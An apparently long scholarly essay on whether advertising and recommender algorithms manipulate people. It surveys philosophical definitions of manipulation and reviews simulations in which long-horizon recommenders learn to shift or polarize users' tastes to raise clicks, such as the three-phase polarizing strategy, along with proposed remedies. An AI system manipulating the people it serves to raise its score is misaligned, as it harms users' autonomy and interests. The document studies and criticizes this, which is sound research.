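It seems better to keep Colburn's definition but claim less for it. A covert explanation shows that a person has not yet decided on a want for herself. Bruckner is right that it doesn't show that the want is bad for her or that she ought to give it up. Colburn (2015) claims more in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, where he proposes that satisfying a preference contributes to a person's life going well if and only if the preference has no covert explanation. This seems to imply that Parfit's addict, who knows exactly why he wants the drug, benefits from every dose.

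### What the advertiser intends

The cinema manager wants the audience to want ice cream and needs them not to notice how the desire arose, whereas the hungry Aesop who ate the fox's grapes did not care what the fox would want afterwards. The manager's intent makes him or her easy to hold responsible. It also suggests telling the audience how the desire arose so they can decide whether they want ice cream, a remedy that would not help Parfit's addict. The disclosure has to be specific, because a Pongo Peach customer could read a general notice about advertisers exploiting unconscious desires, agree with it, and still believe that she only wants to look good.

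Good intentions do not fix what is wrong with a want created by advertising. Aylsworth imagines a man, Ricardo, who tells his favourite news site that he would like to read a wider range of views but keeps returning to the same few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements hinting that broader reading will make him sexier. He starts reading more widely and says he enjoys the articles. The site's operators were pursuing a goal he gave them, so they are less to blame than the cinema manager. But his new reading habit has the same sort of explanation as the cinema audience's desire for ice cream.

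Intent can also be less specific than the manager's. Suppose the agency behind Pongo Peach tried 20 advertisements and kept the one that sold the most, without asking why it worked. The agency intended to sell cosmetics and make people want them, but nobody there intended to exploit a desire for adventure or knew that the advertisement did. The explanation for the customer's want is just as hidden as it would be if a psychologist had planned the campaign. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) would count the agency as manipulative if it disregarded the fact that part of its influence was hidden, though *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) criticizes definitions based on hidden influence as both too broad and too narrow. If the law required proof that someone meant to exploit the desire for adventure, the agency could protect itself by never finding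 out why its advertisements worked. An investigator would do better to ask which advertisements it tested, what it measured and why it kept the winner.

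## YouTube's "watch next" list and whether manipulation needs intent

The agency that tested 20 advertisements for Pongo Peach didn't know why the winner worked, but its staff wrote all 20 and meant to make people want cosmetics. YouTube's "watch next" list involves less intent. Put simply, software predicts how likely a viewer is to engage with each video, ranks the videos accordingly, and improves its predictions by recording what people watch. Engineers choose the score and build the system that raises it, but none of them chooses what a particular viewer will see next or what he will come to want.

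In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), the philosopher Michael Klenk imagines a viewer who watches increasingly far-right videos on YouTube until he believes that the Democrats stole the 2020 US election. Suppose he first opened the site to learn how to mend a bicycle, and a year later he goes there for news of stolen elections. How often this happens is an empirical question. Philosophers disagree about whether it is manipulation, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone has to intend the result.

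### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three families. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Others treat it as trickery, which includes lying and provoking misplaced guilt or jealousy. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, tricks Othello into a false belief about his wife and into the rage that follows. Still others see it as pressure short of coercion, such as nagging or threatening to sulk.

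The pressure account of manipulation fits the list worst, because the man can close the page without penalty. The trickery account fits better. Noggle held in a 1996 version of it that attention, like belief, can go wrong, in its case by dwelling on things that matter less. A year of videos about rigged elections could distort both. But Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states, and it is hard to find anyone who attempted this.

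Whether the list bypasses the man's reason depends on what "bypass" means. He hears arguments and finds them convincing, so he does deliberate. If every influence that works partly through feeling bypasses reason, then so do gruesome pictures of what smoking does to people, which are not obviously manipulative.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They regard this as close to the trickery view, although the encyclopedia groups it with bypassing reason. They call an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and the fears or troubles of one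 person at one moment. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers feel stressed, useless or like a failure. Facebook says it never used this information to target advertisements. If its staff had secretly done so, it would clearly have been manipulation under this definition.

The man with the bicycle is a harder case. He knows that software picks his videos, but not why it picked this one, and he would struggle to find out. The software may well exploit a weakness that shows up in his viewing history, perhaps a taste for outrage. The intention is doubtful, though. YouTube's managers intend people to keep watching, and if that is enough, they are manipulating him through the list. If they must also intend to hide the influence or exploit his weaknesses, perhaps nobody manipulated him.

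On either reading, only people can be manipulators, because Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence others, and the list is the technology being used. An engineer or manager who knew how the list was influencing viewers, and kept it running for that reason, would be accountable. If nobody knew, then on the stricter reading nobody can be accused of manipulation, though the company may still have been careless.

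Susser and colleagues think hidden influence does its deeper harm to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

The best-known objection to the covertness condition is that people often manipulate others openly. A mother who tells her son not to worry, she'll just spend Christmas alone, is obviously trying to make him feel guilty. He may see this, feel guilty anyway and book the train. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. On their view, the mother attempted to manipulate her son but did not, strictly speaking, succeed, which is an odd description of a tactic that worked. Some manipulators also hide neither their method nor their goal, like the teenager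 nagging for a new phone in one of the encyclopedia's examples.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss other replies. One is that an open guilt trip is really coercion, but the son could have stayed at home. A better reply distinguishes general knowledge from awareness in the moment, since a person may know that Facebook is trying to manipulate him but lose sight of this while scrolling. That may be true of many late nights on YouTube, but it doesn't explain the son's case, because he can think of nothing except what his mother is doing.

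Hidden influence isn't always manipulation, either. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk gives the example of a nurse assisting in an operation, whose influence the patient may not notice. He grants that covertness helps to separate manipulation from coercion. Open influence looks like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly, and if the target is willing, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Klenk concludes that philosophers need another way to draw the distinction, one that allows guilt trips to count as manipulation.

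### An aim and recklessness

The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be odd to apologize for having manipulated someone without meaning to or realizing it. Jongepier and Klenk take her to be saying that manipulators must at least be able to form intentions and act on them. But a manipulator need not think of what she is doing as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron argues that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough. The manipulator aims to get the other person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. She need not even be aware of that aim. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

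This account can cover both trickery and pressure because it concerns the manipulator's frame of mind. It covers the mother at Christmas, since she can be reckless with her son's feelings without hiding anything.

Baron's account applies to the people who run YouTube's list, since she is describing people and software has aims only in a technical sense, such as the "intent" that Carroll and colleagues attribute to systems. A product manager who wants viewers to stay longer does have an aim. Whether he is also reckless depends on what he knows. Lawyers usually call someone reckless if he sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if he fails to see a risk that he should have seen. Suppose the manager has read research showing that the list draws some viewers to videos by exploiting their anxieties, and he leaves the score unchanged. He is then arguably manipulating those viewers,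 even if he doesn't want anyone to believe anything about elections. An engineer who was unaware of the risk is not manipulating them.

This gives a company a reason not to examine how its algorithm influences people, just as the Pongo Peach agency could protect itself by never asking why its advertisement worked. The encyclopedia mentions the option of counting an algorithm as manipulative if its designer took too little care to stop it from influencing people in manipulative ways. That would cover the incurious engineer, but it requires an independent account of which kinds of influence are manipulative. Also, if people can manipulate by oversight, the apology that Baron finds odd should sound normal.

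A further difficulty is that in a large company, one person may set the target, another tune the system and a third read the complaints, so that nobody has both the aim and the knowledge. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarize a chapter in which Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation through maximizing engagement is an emergent phenomenon that resembles collective action and cannot be traced to one individual's intentions. Baron's conditions could still apply if a company can have aims and run risks as a body, as the law often assumes. The company would then be responsible for the list even if no single employee was.

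### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's definition of manipulation does not require bad intent. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he defines it as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. Giving someone a good argument can still be manipulation if you chose it only because it works, and not because it shows them why they should agree. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win the election.

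Klenk is talking about functions, so something can be aimed at a goal without having a mind. For example, some websites make it hard to cancel a subscription. The function of that design is to keep subscribers, which explains why the page looks as it does even if no individual planned it. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he says that YouTube's recommender "wants" people to spend more time on the site only in a metaphorical sense, which we can make literal by describing what the software optimizes.

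Klenk uses the "watch next" list to illustrate indifference. The list functions to keep people watching, and it does not select an extremist video because the video reveals any reason to watch it. He therefore classifies recommenders like this as manipulative regardless of what their designers intended. He gives little weight even to an apparent confession by Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said that the company knew it was building something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk considers the link between such an intention and the influence on any one user tenuous.

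Klenk calls the same fault negligence in the manuscript *Interpersonal Manipulation*. His test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the person. The list would not have. Suppose it recommends a clear film about adjusting brakes, which is exactly what the man needs. It would have recommended a film about ballot fraud if that had scored slightly higher. By this test, recommending the brake film is as manipulative as recommending the other.

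The manuscript adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and counts a failure to meet either condition as manipulation. Taken literally, this would classify a teacher as manipulative for sincerely trying to explain fractions and only confusing the class. The 2024 definition avoids that problem because it depends only on why someone chose the method.

The brake film shows why indifference may be too broad a criterion. Another example is a designer who makes a play button green because more visitors pressed the green one in a test, not because green reveals a reason to watch. Klenk accepts that his criterion counts some blameless behaviour as manipulation. He thinks lovers may manipulate each other, and parents their young children, without doing anything wrong, because he separates the question of whether something is manipulation from whether it is bad.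 He also denies that all influence other than argument is manipulative, since a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons too. Someone who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulating its readers without caring about the lives of all of them. Still, Klenk admits that it remains a challenge to avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

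His account of manipulation is so broad that calling YouTube manipulative becomes less useful to a critic. If the green button, the brake film and the ballot film are all manipulative, the critic still has to explain what is wrong with the ballot film.

One can also object that a system without attitudes cannot be indifferent. One might think that indifference means not caring about something one could have cared about, and a list could never have cared. Klenk can reply that the term describes how the list works, in that the goal of revealing reasons plays no part in explaining what it selects. The same is true of a landslide, but a landslide, unlike the list, does not have the function of influencing people.

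On this reply, we can still call the list manipulative, but we can't blame the software for it. Negligence ordinarily means failing to take care that one owed and could have taken. Only people can be negligent in this sense, and the obvious candidates are those who chose a score that ignores viewers' reasons when they could have chosen another. Klenk allows for seeing such software either as a tool that a firm uses manipulatively or as itself an agent of manipulation.

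### The algorithm as the manipulator

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2024) are willing to call the algorithm itself the manipulator. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds software to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, with interest measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the software shows Americans of every political persuasion extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathize with the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer neither expected this nor tried to manipulate anyone, yet at least the viewers who are repelled seem to be victims of manipulation.

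Deleting intention from the definition would make it too broad. In another of their examples, Daniel is three months sober when he sees someone at dinner who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger didn't manipulate him. Pepp and colleagues therefore propose that a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it both tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and is there partly because of this tendency. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, but the software shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

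An optimizer easily meets the requirement about explanation, because tuning keeps whatever raises the score. Showing that the influence bypasses reason is harder. The man would have chosen the brake film on reflection, so recommending it isn't manipulative on this account, which seems a better result than Klenk's. To show that the ballot films are different, an investigator would need to know how many of them the man would have chosen on reflection, and his viewing history doesn't contain that information.

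The account may also miss some manipulation. Suppose campaign software learned to send each voter whichever sound argument was most likely to win her vote. It would do what Gorin's politician does, but without necessarily bypassing anyone's reason.

The company is still responsible if the algorithm is the manipulator. Pepp and colleagues conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems, whatever particular engineers intended. A dog owner has a similar duty to shut the gate. Some philosophers prefer a less literal description, and Sven Nyholm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. The wording makes little practical difference if the company has to take the same precautions.

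### Whether we need a definition

Three books from 2025 show that the debate remains unsettled. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) argues that trickery and pressure both involve mistakes. On his Mistake Account, trickery leads people into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while pressure leads them into akrasia, or acting against their own better judgement. The "watch next" list could do either. The man with the bicycle has acquired a false belief, and another viewer may watch one more video even though she thinks she ought to go to bed. But an influence can work through a mistake that nobody aimed at, so anyone who thinks that manipulation needs intent must add intent as a further condition.

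According to the encyclopedia, Cohen doubts in his own book that pressure works through akrasia. The son might sensibly decide that a quiet life is worth a train ticket, in which case he gives in to his mother without acting against his judgement. Cohen argues that no set of conditions defines manipulation. Influences resemble the clearest cases more or less closely, depending on features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and being intended to operate a person like a mechanism. The "watch next" list has some of these features but not obviously the intent, so on his view it could fall somewhere in the middle, with no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

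In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. The team wanted to know whether this would change the emotions that users displayed, and it did. These researchers were clearly trying to influence people, whereas a recommender might come to produce a similar effect on its own and keep doing so because it raised engagement.

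According to the encyclopedia, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of it. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out influences that governments should regulate. This approach is sensible as far as it goes, but to apply it to the "watch next" list, lawmakers would still have to decide whether the right protects people from influences that nobody intended.

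It makes sense to judge the list and the managers responsible for it by different accounts. Pepp and colleagues' conditions are the best guide to whether the list manipulates viewers, because they can distinguish the brake film from the ballot film without anyone having to know what an engineer intended. Baron's conditions are better for deciding whether a manager has manipulated people, since they require him to have wanted something from viewers and taken a risk with them. A company might therefore have to repair a manipulative list even though none of its staff had manipulated anyone.

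### The fox as a test case

The original fox meets several of these conditions. He doesn't know why he stopped wanting grapes, and the change works through a weakness, his dislike of frustration, and bypasses his reasoning. But nobody is trying to influence him or being reckless with him, so he isn't manipulated in Susser and colleagues' sense or Baron's. Klenk's indifference view doesn't apply either, because although the vine doesn't reveal any reasons to him, influencing foxes isn't its function. The intention-free view also doesn't apply, because the effect of the vine's height on foxes' wants doesn't explain why the vine is high.

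The hungry Aesop who stole the grapes wronged the fox but wasn't trying to influence him. Klenk, however, distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. Building on Enoch's work on adaptive preferences, he argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, Klenk says, the result would have been tragic but not manipulated. On this account, the fox under the high vine isn't manipulated either, but the robbed fox seems to be, even though the thief never thought about what the fox wanted. This use of the word is too broad, since we can fully explain the case by saying that Aesop wronged the fox and the fox adapted.

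Suppose a vineyard uses software to set the height of its trellises to reduce visits from foxes. The software tries several heights and keeps the one at which foxes stop wanting grapes and never come back. Each fox has an adaptive preference, like the fox in the fable, but here the trellis is that high because that height changes what foxes want. If we extend the intention-free view to foxes, the software has manipulated them. On Baron's account, the owner, who only wanted fewer foxes, has manipulated them if he was reckless about how the software would keep them away. Someone who follows Raz could still object that the software has only changed the foxes' options, and that they have adapted to a high trellis as they would to a high vine.

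## A simulated recommender that scores higher by changing its users

A recommender can come to shape its users' tastes, as the vineyard's software shaped what foxes want, even if no one programs it to. Simple arithmetic shows when doing so raises its score.

Take an invented example in which a video app is scored on clicks. One user likes long interviews and clicks on an average of 0.6 per session when the app offers them. When it offers prank clips instead, he clicks on only 0.3. But three sessions of pranks give him a taste for them, and from then on he clicks on 0.9 per session. The app can keep offering him interviews, or it can offer pranks and get fewer clicks for three sessions, then more once his taste has changed.

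| Sessions counted | Clicks if the app serves interviews | Clicks if the app switches to pranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Over ten sessions, pranks earn 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.2 clicks, against 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 for interviews. The objective is the same in every row and doesn't include taste. The rows differ only in the planning horizon, which is the length of time over which the software adds up its score. Tuning the app on ten sessions instead of one would switch it from serving interviews to serving pranks.

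Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a click for each session of delay. Switching to pranks loses 0.3 clicks in each of the first three sessions and gains 0.3 in every later session. If the sessions go on indefinitely, switching raises the discounted total of clicks when the discount factor is above about 0.79 (the cube root of one half).

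Recommenders traditionally aimed to satisfy users' current desires. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend of optimizing for long-term engagement. Companies typically did this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward.

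### A path to the score that runs through the user

A causal influence diagram represents such a problem with a square for the system's decision, a diamond for its score and circles for everything else. Arrows show what influences what. For the video app, one arrow runs from the choice of video straight to clicks, another from the choice of video to the user's later taste, and a third from that taste to his later clicks.

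Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives*. The definition supposes that the app could choose how its decision affects the user's taste separately from the decision's other effects. The app has an instrumental control incentive on his taste if that choice would change its expected score, whichever best-scoring strategy it follows. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the taste, to the score.

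The app has an incentive to influence something about the user only if its choices can change that thing and the change would affect his clicks. The taste he had before he opened the app affects his clicks, but the app can't change the past, so it has no incentive to influence that taste. If the videos also changed how he cooks, but his cooking had no effect on his clicks, the app would have no incentive to influence his cooking, even if the videos changed it a lot.

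A path through the user's taste does not show that a particular change to that taste would raise the recommender's score. The path exists over both four and ten sessions, but over four, pranks get only 1.8 clicks, compared with 2.4 for the alternative. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help compare the strength of incentives, and that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing them.

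A diagram of a recommender can easily leave out users' tastes, because the software never observes them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because he sees his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A diagram containing only the records would leave out this difference in taste, so it would also leave out how the software can raise its score by changing what users care about.

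### Three early simulations

If long horizons create the incentive, engineers might hope to avoid it by keeping horizons short. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this works. They call an incentive hidden if the software behaves as though it had no such incentive, and revealed if the software would learn to act on it with enough training.

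One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds a full point to the next round. A learner tuned only on the present round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate. Each still learned from the present round alone, but those whose earlier cooperation had raised their scores were more likely to be copied.

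The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Its users grew more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who liked its choices came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and sped up changes in who used the service. The extra drift appeared only among learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues had built drift into the simulation, so their finding is that changing the training method increased it while the score stayed the same.

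Companies can do something similar without meaning to. If a company runs several versions of a recommender for six months and keeps the one that retained the most users, it is selecting for results over six months, even if every version was tuned only on the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a long-horizon recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Seeing articles from the opposing side strengthened partisan users' preference for their own side, a simplified version of an effect reported in research on social media.

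The software learned a three-phase strategy for every type of user except the centrist. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the other side, which users seldom clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more eager to read. The software also used this strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

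A crude alternative that recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had done best earned similar rewards. So the software could have largely left users' politics alone and lost few or no clicks, yet repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy. Because the score doesn't include the harm of polarizing users, an optimizer doesn't weigh that harm against a small gain in clicks.

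In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users behaved much like the fox. They predicted what the recommender would show them and shifted towards tastes it seemed likely to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already had. The model represents this shift as a choice, though it would fit an unchosen shift just as well. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, and so easier to engage.

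They then measured engagement by the taste users had at the time, the taste they started with, and the taste they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | By taste at the time | By starting taste | By taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifting taste | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

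The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting its users' tastes towards a single region. What they ended up watching was worth nothing to them by the standards they started with. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less far.

The simulated users adapted to what they expected to get, and the long-horizon recommender scored higher by exploiting that, so the result fits both adaptation and manipulation. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and they warn that not every real setting is like that. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether real feeds shift their tastes.

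### Does the recommender intend to change its users?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention without mentioning consciousness. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. They work out what he would have done by assuming that he maximizes expected utility.

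They discuss the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one man. The bystander would pull the lever even if this made no difference to the man, so by the rough definition he doesn't intend the man's death. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Pulling the lever would be pointless if it didn't cause the trolley to hit him, so the bystander does intend the collision, as a means of saving the five.

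A change in the user's taste can likewise be a side effect or a means. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) counts an influence as intentional if the system has an incentive to influence something and does so. This test is easy to apply but a little broad, since a system could have the incentive and still shift someone's taste by accident.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. The paper suggests using this kind of adaptation to distinguish directed influence from incidental influence. A stricter test for a recommender is therefore whether it would act differently if shifting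 the user no longer raised its score.

Suppose the prank fan clicked on 0.6 videos a session after his taste changed, instead of 0.9. Switching him to pranks would then lower his total clicks, because the app would never recover the 0.9 clicks lost in the first three sessions. If the app would serve him interviews under these conditions, it had been serving pranks because they changed his taste, but if it would still serve pranks, something else explains the choice.

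An investigator has to apply this test to the training as well as the finished software. Once training stops, a recommender usually keeps showing pranks even if they no longer raise its score, just as a thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, and the recommender would have turned out differently had it trained on other users. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In this technical sense, the intent therefore belongs to the recommender together with its training.

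Kasirzadeh and Evans use a closely related test. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Researchers can simulate that world. To test a live service, an investigator would need enough access to retrain the system with a different score or on simulated users, and records of what it showed people would not be enough.

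### A small catalogue

A hypothetical town library lends forty films through an app. Most are westerns because a local collector donated them. Borrowers who once preferred comedies come to like westerns, and lending goes up. The library benefits from the change in taste, just as the video app does.

But the library would have the same forty films even if a taste for westerns didn't increase lending, because they came from the collector's donation. Its borrowers have adapted to a small catalogue, and the library can remedy that by buying some comedies.

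Now suppose the library installs software that chooses which films to keep, and tunes it to maximize lending over two years. The software drops the remaining comedies because borrowers who can't get them learn to like westerns and then borrow more. The borrowers may end up with the same taste as in the earlier case and form it in the same way, but now the catalogue is small because a small catalogue changes their taste. Buying comedies would help only until the software dropped them again.

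The program that orders maths exercises would also pass the test, so passing doesn't make an influence harmful. A company may still be to blame if its recommender fails the test. A short-horizon recommender may shift tastes only as a side effect, but its makers may have known that it would.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness for the people involved. They start with how much more likely a person's action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, then reduce that figure if the alternative was more costly. Suppose a manager believes that a long horizon has an 80% chance of shifting users' tastes and a short one 30%. The difference is 0.5. If the short horizon costs the company 2 units more, and we set the constant that determines how much costs count to 10, we multiply 0.5 by (10 − 2)/10 and get 0.4. The constant is a matter of judgement, so the result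 is less precise than it looks.

The definition uses the probabilities the person held before acting, but it excuses people who saw no risk only if their beliefs were reasonable. A manager is therefore not excused merely for never looking into the matter. After simulations like these, it is hard to see how the manager of a long-horizon recommender could reasonably put the risk at zero.

### Changing what the score rewards

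The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. With a horizon of fewer than six sessions, the video app gains nothing by switching to pranks. But population-based training can restore the incentive, and a recommender with a short horizon can change people's tastes even without one. A short horizon also prevents a recommender from learning that something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of music, becomes rewarding after a few weeks.

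Another remedy keeps the long horizon but removes the reward for changing the user. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. If the model describes the man as he was when he liked interviews, ten sessions of pranks earn 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 and ten of interviews still earn 6.0. He might come to love pranks, but that would not raise the app's reward.

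Whether the remedy works depends on how engineers build the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly train such models on past users' behaviour. If those users had already been through the three sessions of pranks, the model may have learned that people click on pranks more after seeing a few. The recommender's predicted score would then again include the gain from changing its users. Everitt and colleagues had warned about this and suggested training the model to predict how each post would do if people saw it on its own.

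Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a different objection, which is that someone may take up politics for reasons of his own, and a recommender relying on an old model of him would keep withholding political articles. The method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues can partly answer this. The software judges each action by the score it would earn if the user's preferences developed as they would have under some default action. One version uses the user's current preferences at each decision and assumes they will stay the same afterwards.

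They illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push him into the river. Their objective doesn't reward the robot for clearing the path that way, so it takes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot uses the short path. A recommender built like this would adapt to a user who took up politics on his own, but would have no incentive to push him into it. It would also adapt if its own earlier recommendations had changed him by accident, so small side effects could accumulate.

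Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew more interested in what they saw. The method therefore depends on what the researchers call stability, which means that people's preferences are robust enough that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, but say that stability is hard to prove.

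A third approach discourages the shift itself. Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the long-horizon recommender's objective, which rewarded it for showing videos that users would have liked with their starting taste and with the taste they would have developed under random recommendations. In the last row of their results, users stayed much closer to both tastes, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30%. The researchers call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

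If such a penalty is too light, it only delays the point at which changing the user scores higher. Suppose the video app adds to its clicks a weighted count of the clicks that the user's original taste would have produced. At full weight, interviews beat pranks by 12.0 to 10.2 over ten sessions, and pranks never catch up, no matter how many sessions follow. At half weight, interviews still win over ten sessions, by 9.0 to 8.7, but the two plans tie at twelve sessions, and pranks win by 19.2 to 18.0 over twenty.

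Someone also has to estimate the shift, since no company can look up what its users would have wanted. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from simulated users' past choices. It overestimated the unpenalized recommender's combined score on the three measures, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked the penalized one well ahead. This result is encouraging for comparing two designs, but less so for deciding whether either is safe.

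### No neutral baseline

Measuring a shift in users' tastes requires a baseline. Their starting tastes are a poor one, because people's tastes change all the time and few people would want an app that tries to keep them as they were. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and consider all the available content. No such people exist, so the researchers use the shift that occurs under random recommendations as their baseline and call it a natural shift.

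Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Random recommendations still depend on what is in the catalogue. If nine in ten of the app's videos are pranks, they will teach people to like pranks, and the penalty will treat that change as natural.

Even with the right comparison, the user would rank the options differently before and after his taste changes. Suppose the prank fan would now click on only 0.4 interviews a session. By his original taste, ten sessions of interviews are worth 6.0 and ten of pranks 3.0. By his new taste, the interviews are worth 4.0 and the pranks 9.0. The app's ordinary score, which uses whatever taste he has at the time, is 7.2 for pranks and 6.0 for interviews.

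*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), again with Micah Carroll as lead author, sets out this problem in general form. Reinforcement learning usually uses one fixed function to score outcomes. The paper instead uses a family of functions, one for each set of preferences a person might have, and lets the system's actions change which one applies. It compares eight natural ways to define the system's goal, all of which may either fail to avoid undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

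*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports that, according to the 2024 analysis, existing methods that learn from demonstrations already favour a person's earlier preferences, while those that learn from people's ratings, which chatbot makers often use, favour later ones. It also describes a cautious rule from the 2024 paper, under which a system may follow a plan only if every set of preferences rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes, and often little else would. The rule would stop the app from converting the interview fan, but it could also stop a music teacher from getting a willing pupil through the dull first month of the violin.

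So the objection defeats any claim to have measured exactly how far a system has moved someone from their natural taste, but it is weaker against the charge that the system aimed at the change. To test that charge, we compare the recommender with one that isn't rewarded for the change, which doesn't require knowing what the user would have become without recommendations. Removing the incentive doesn't require a neutral baseline either, only one that the system's action can't affect. Farquhar and colleagues tried three such baselines. Each removed the incentive, and in their simulation all three reduced drift by similar amounts.

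### Asking people how they want to change

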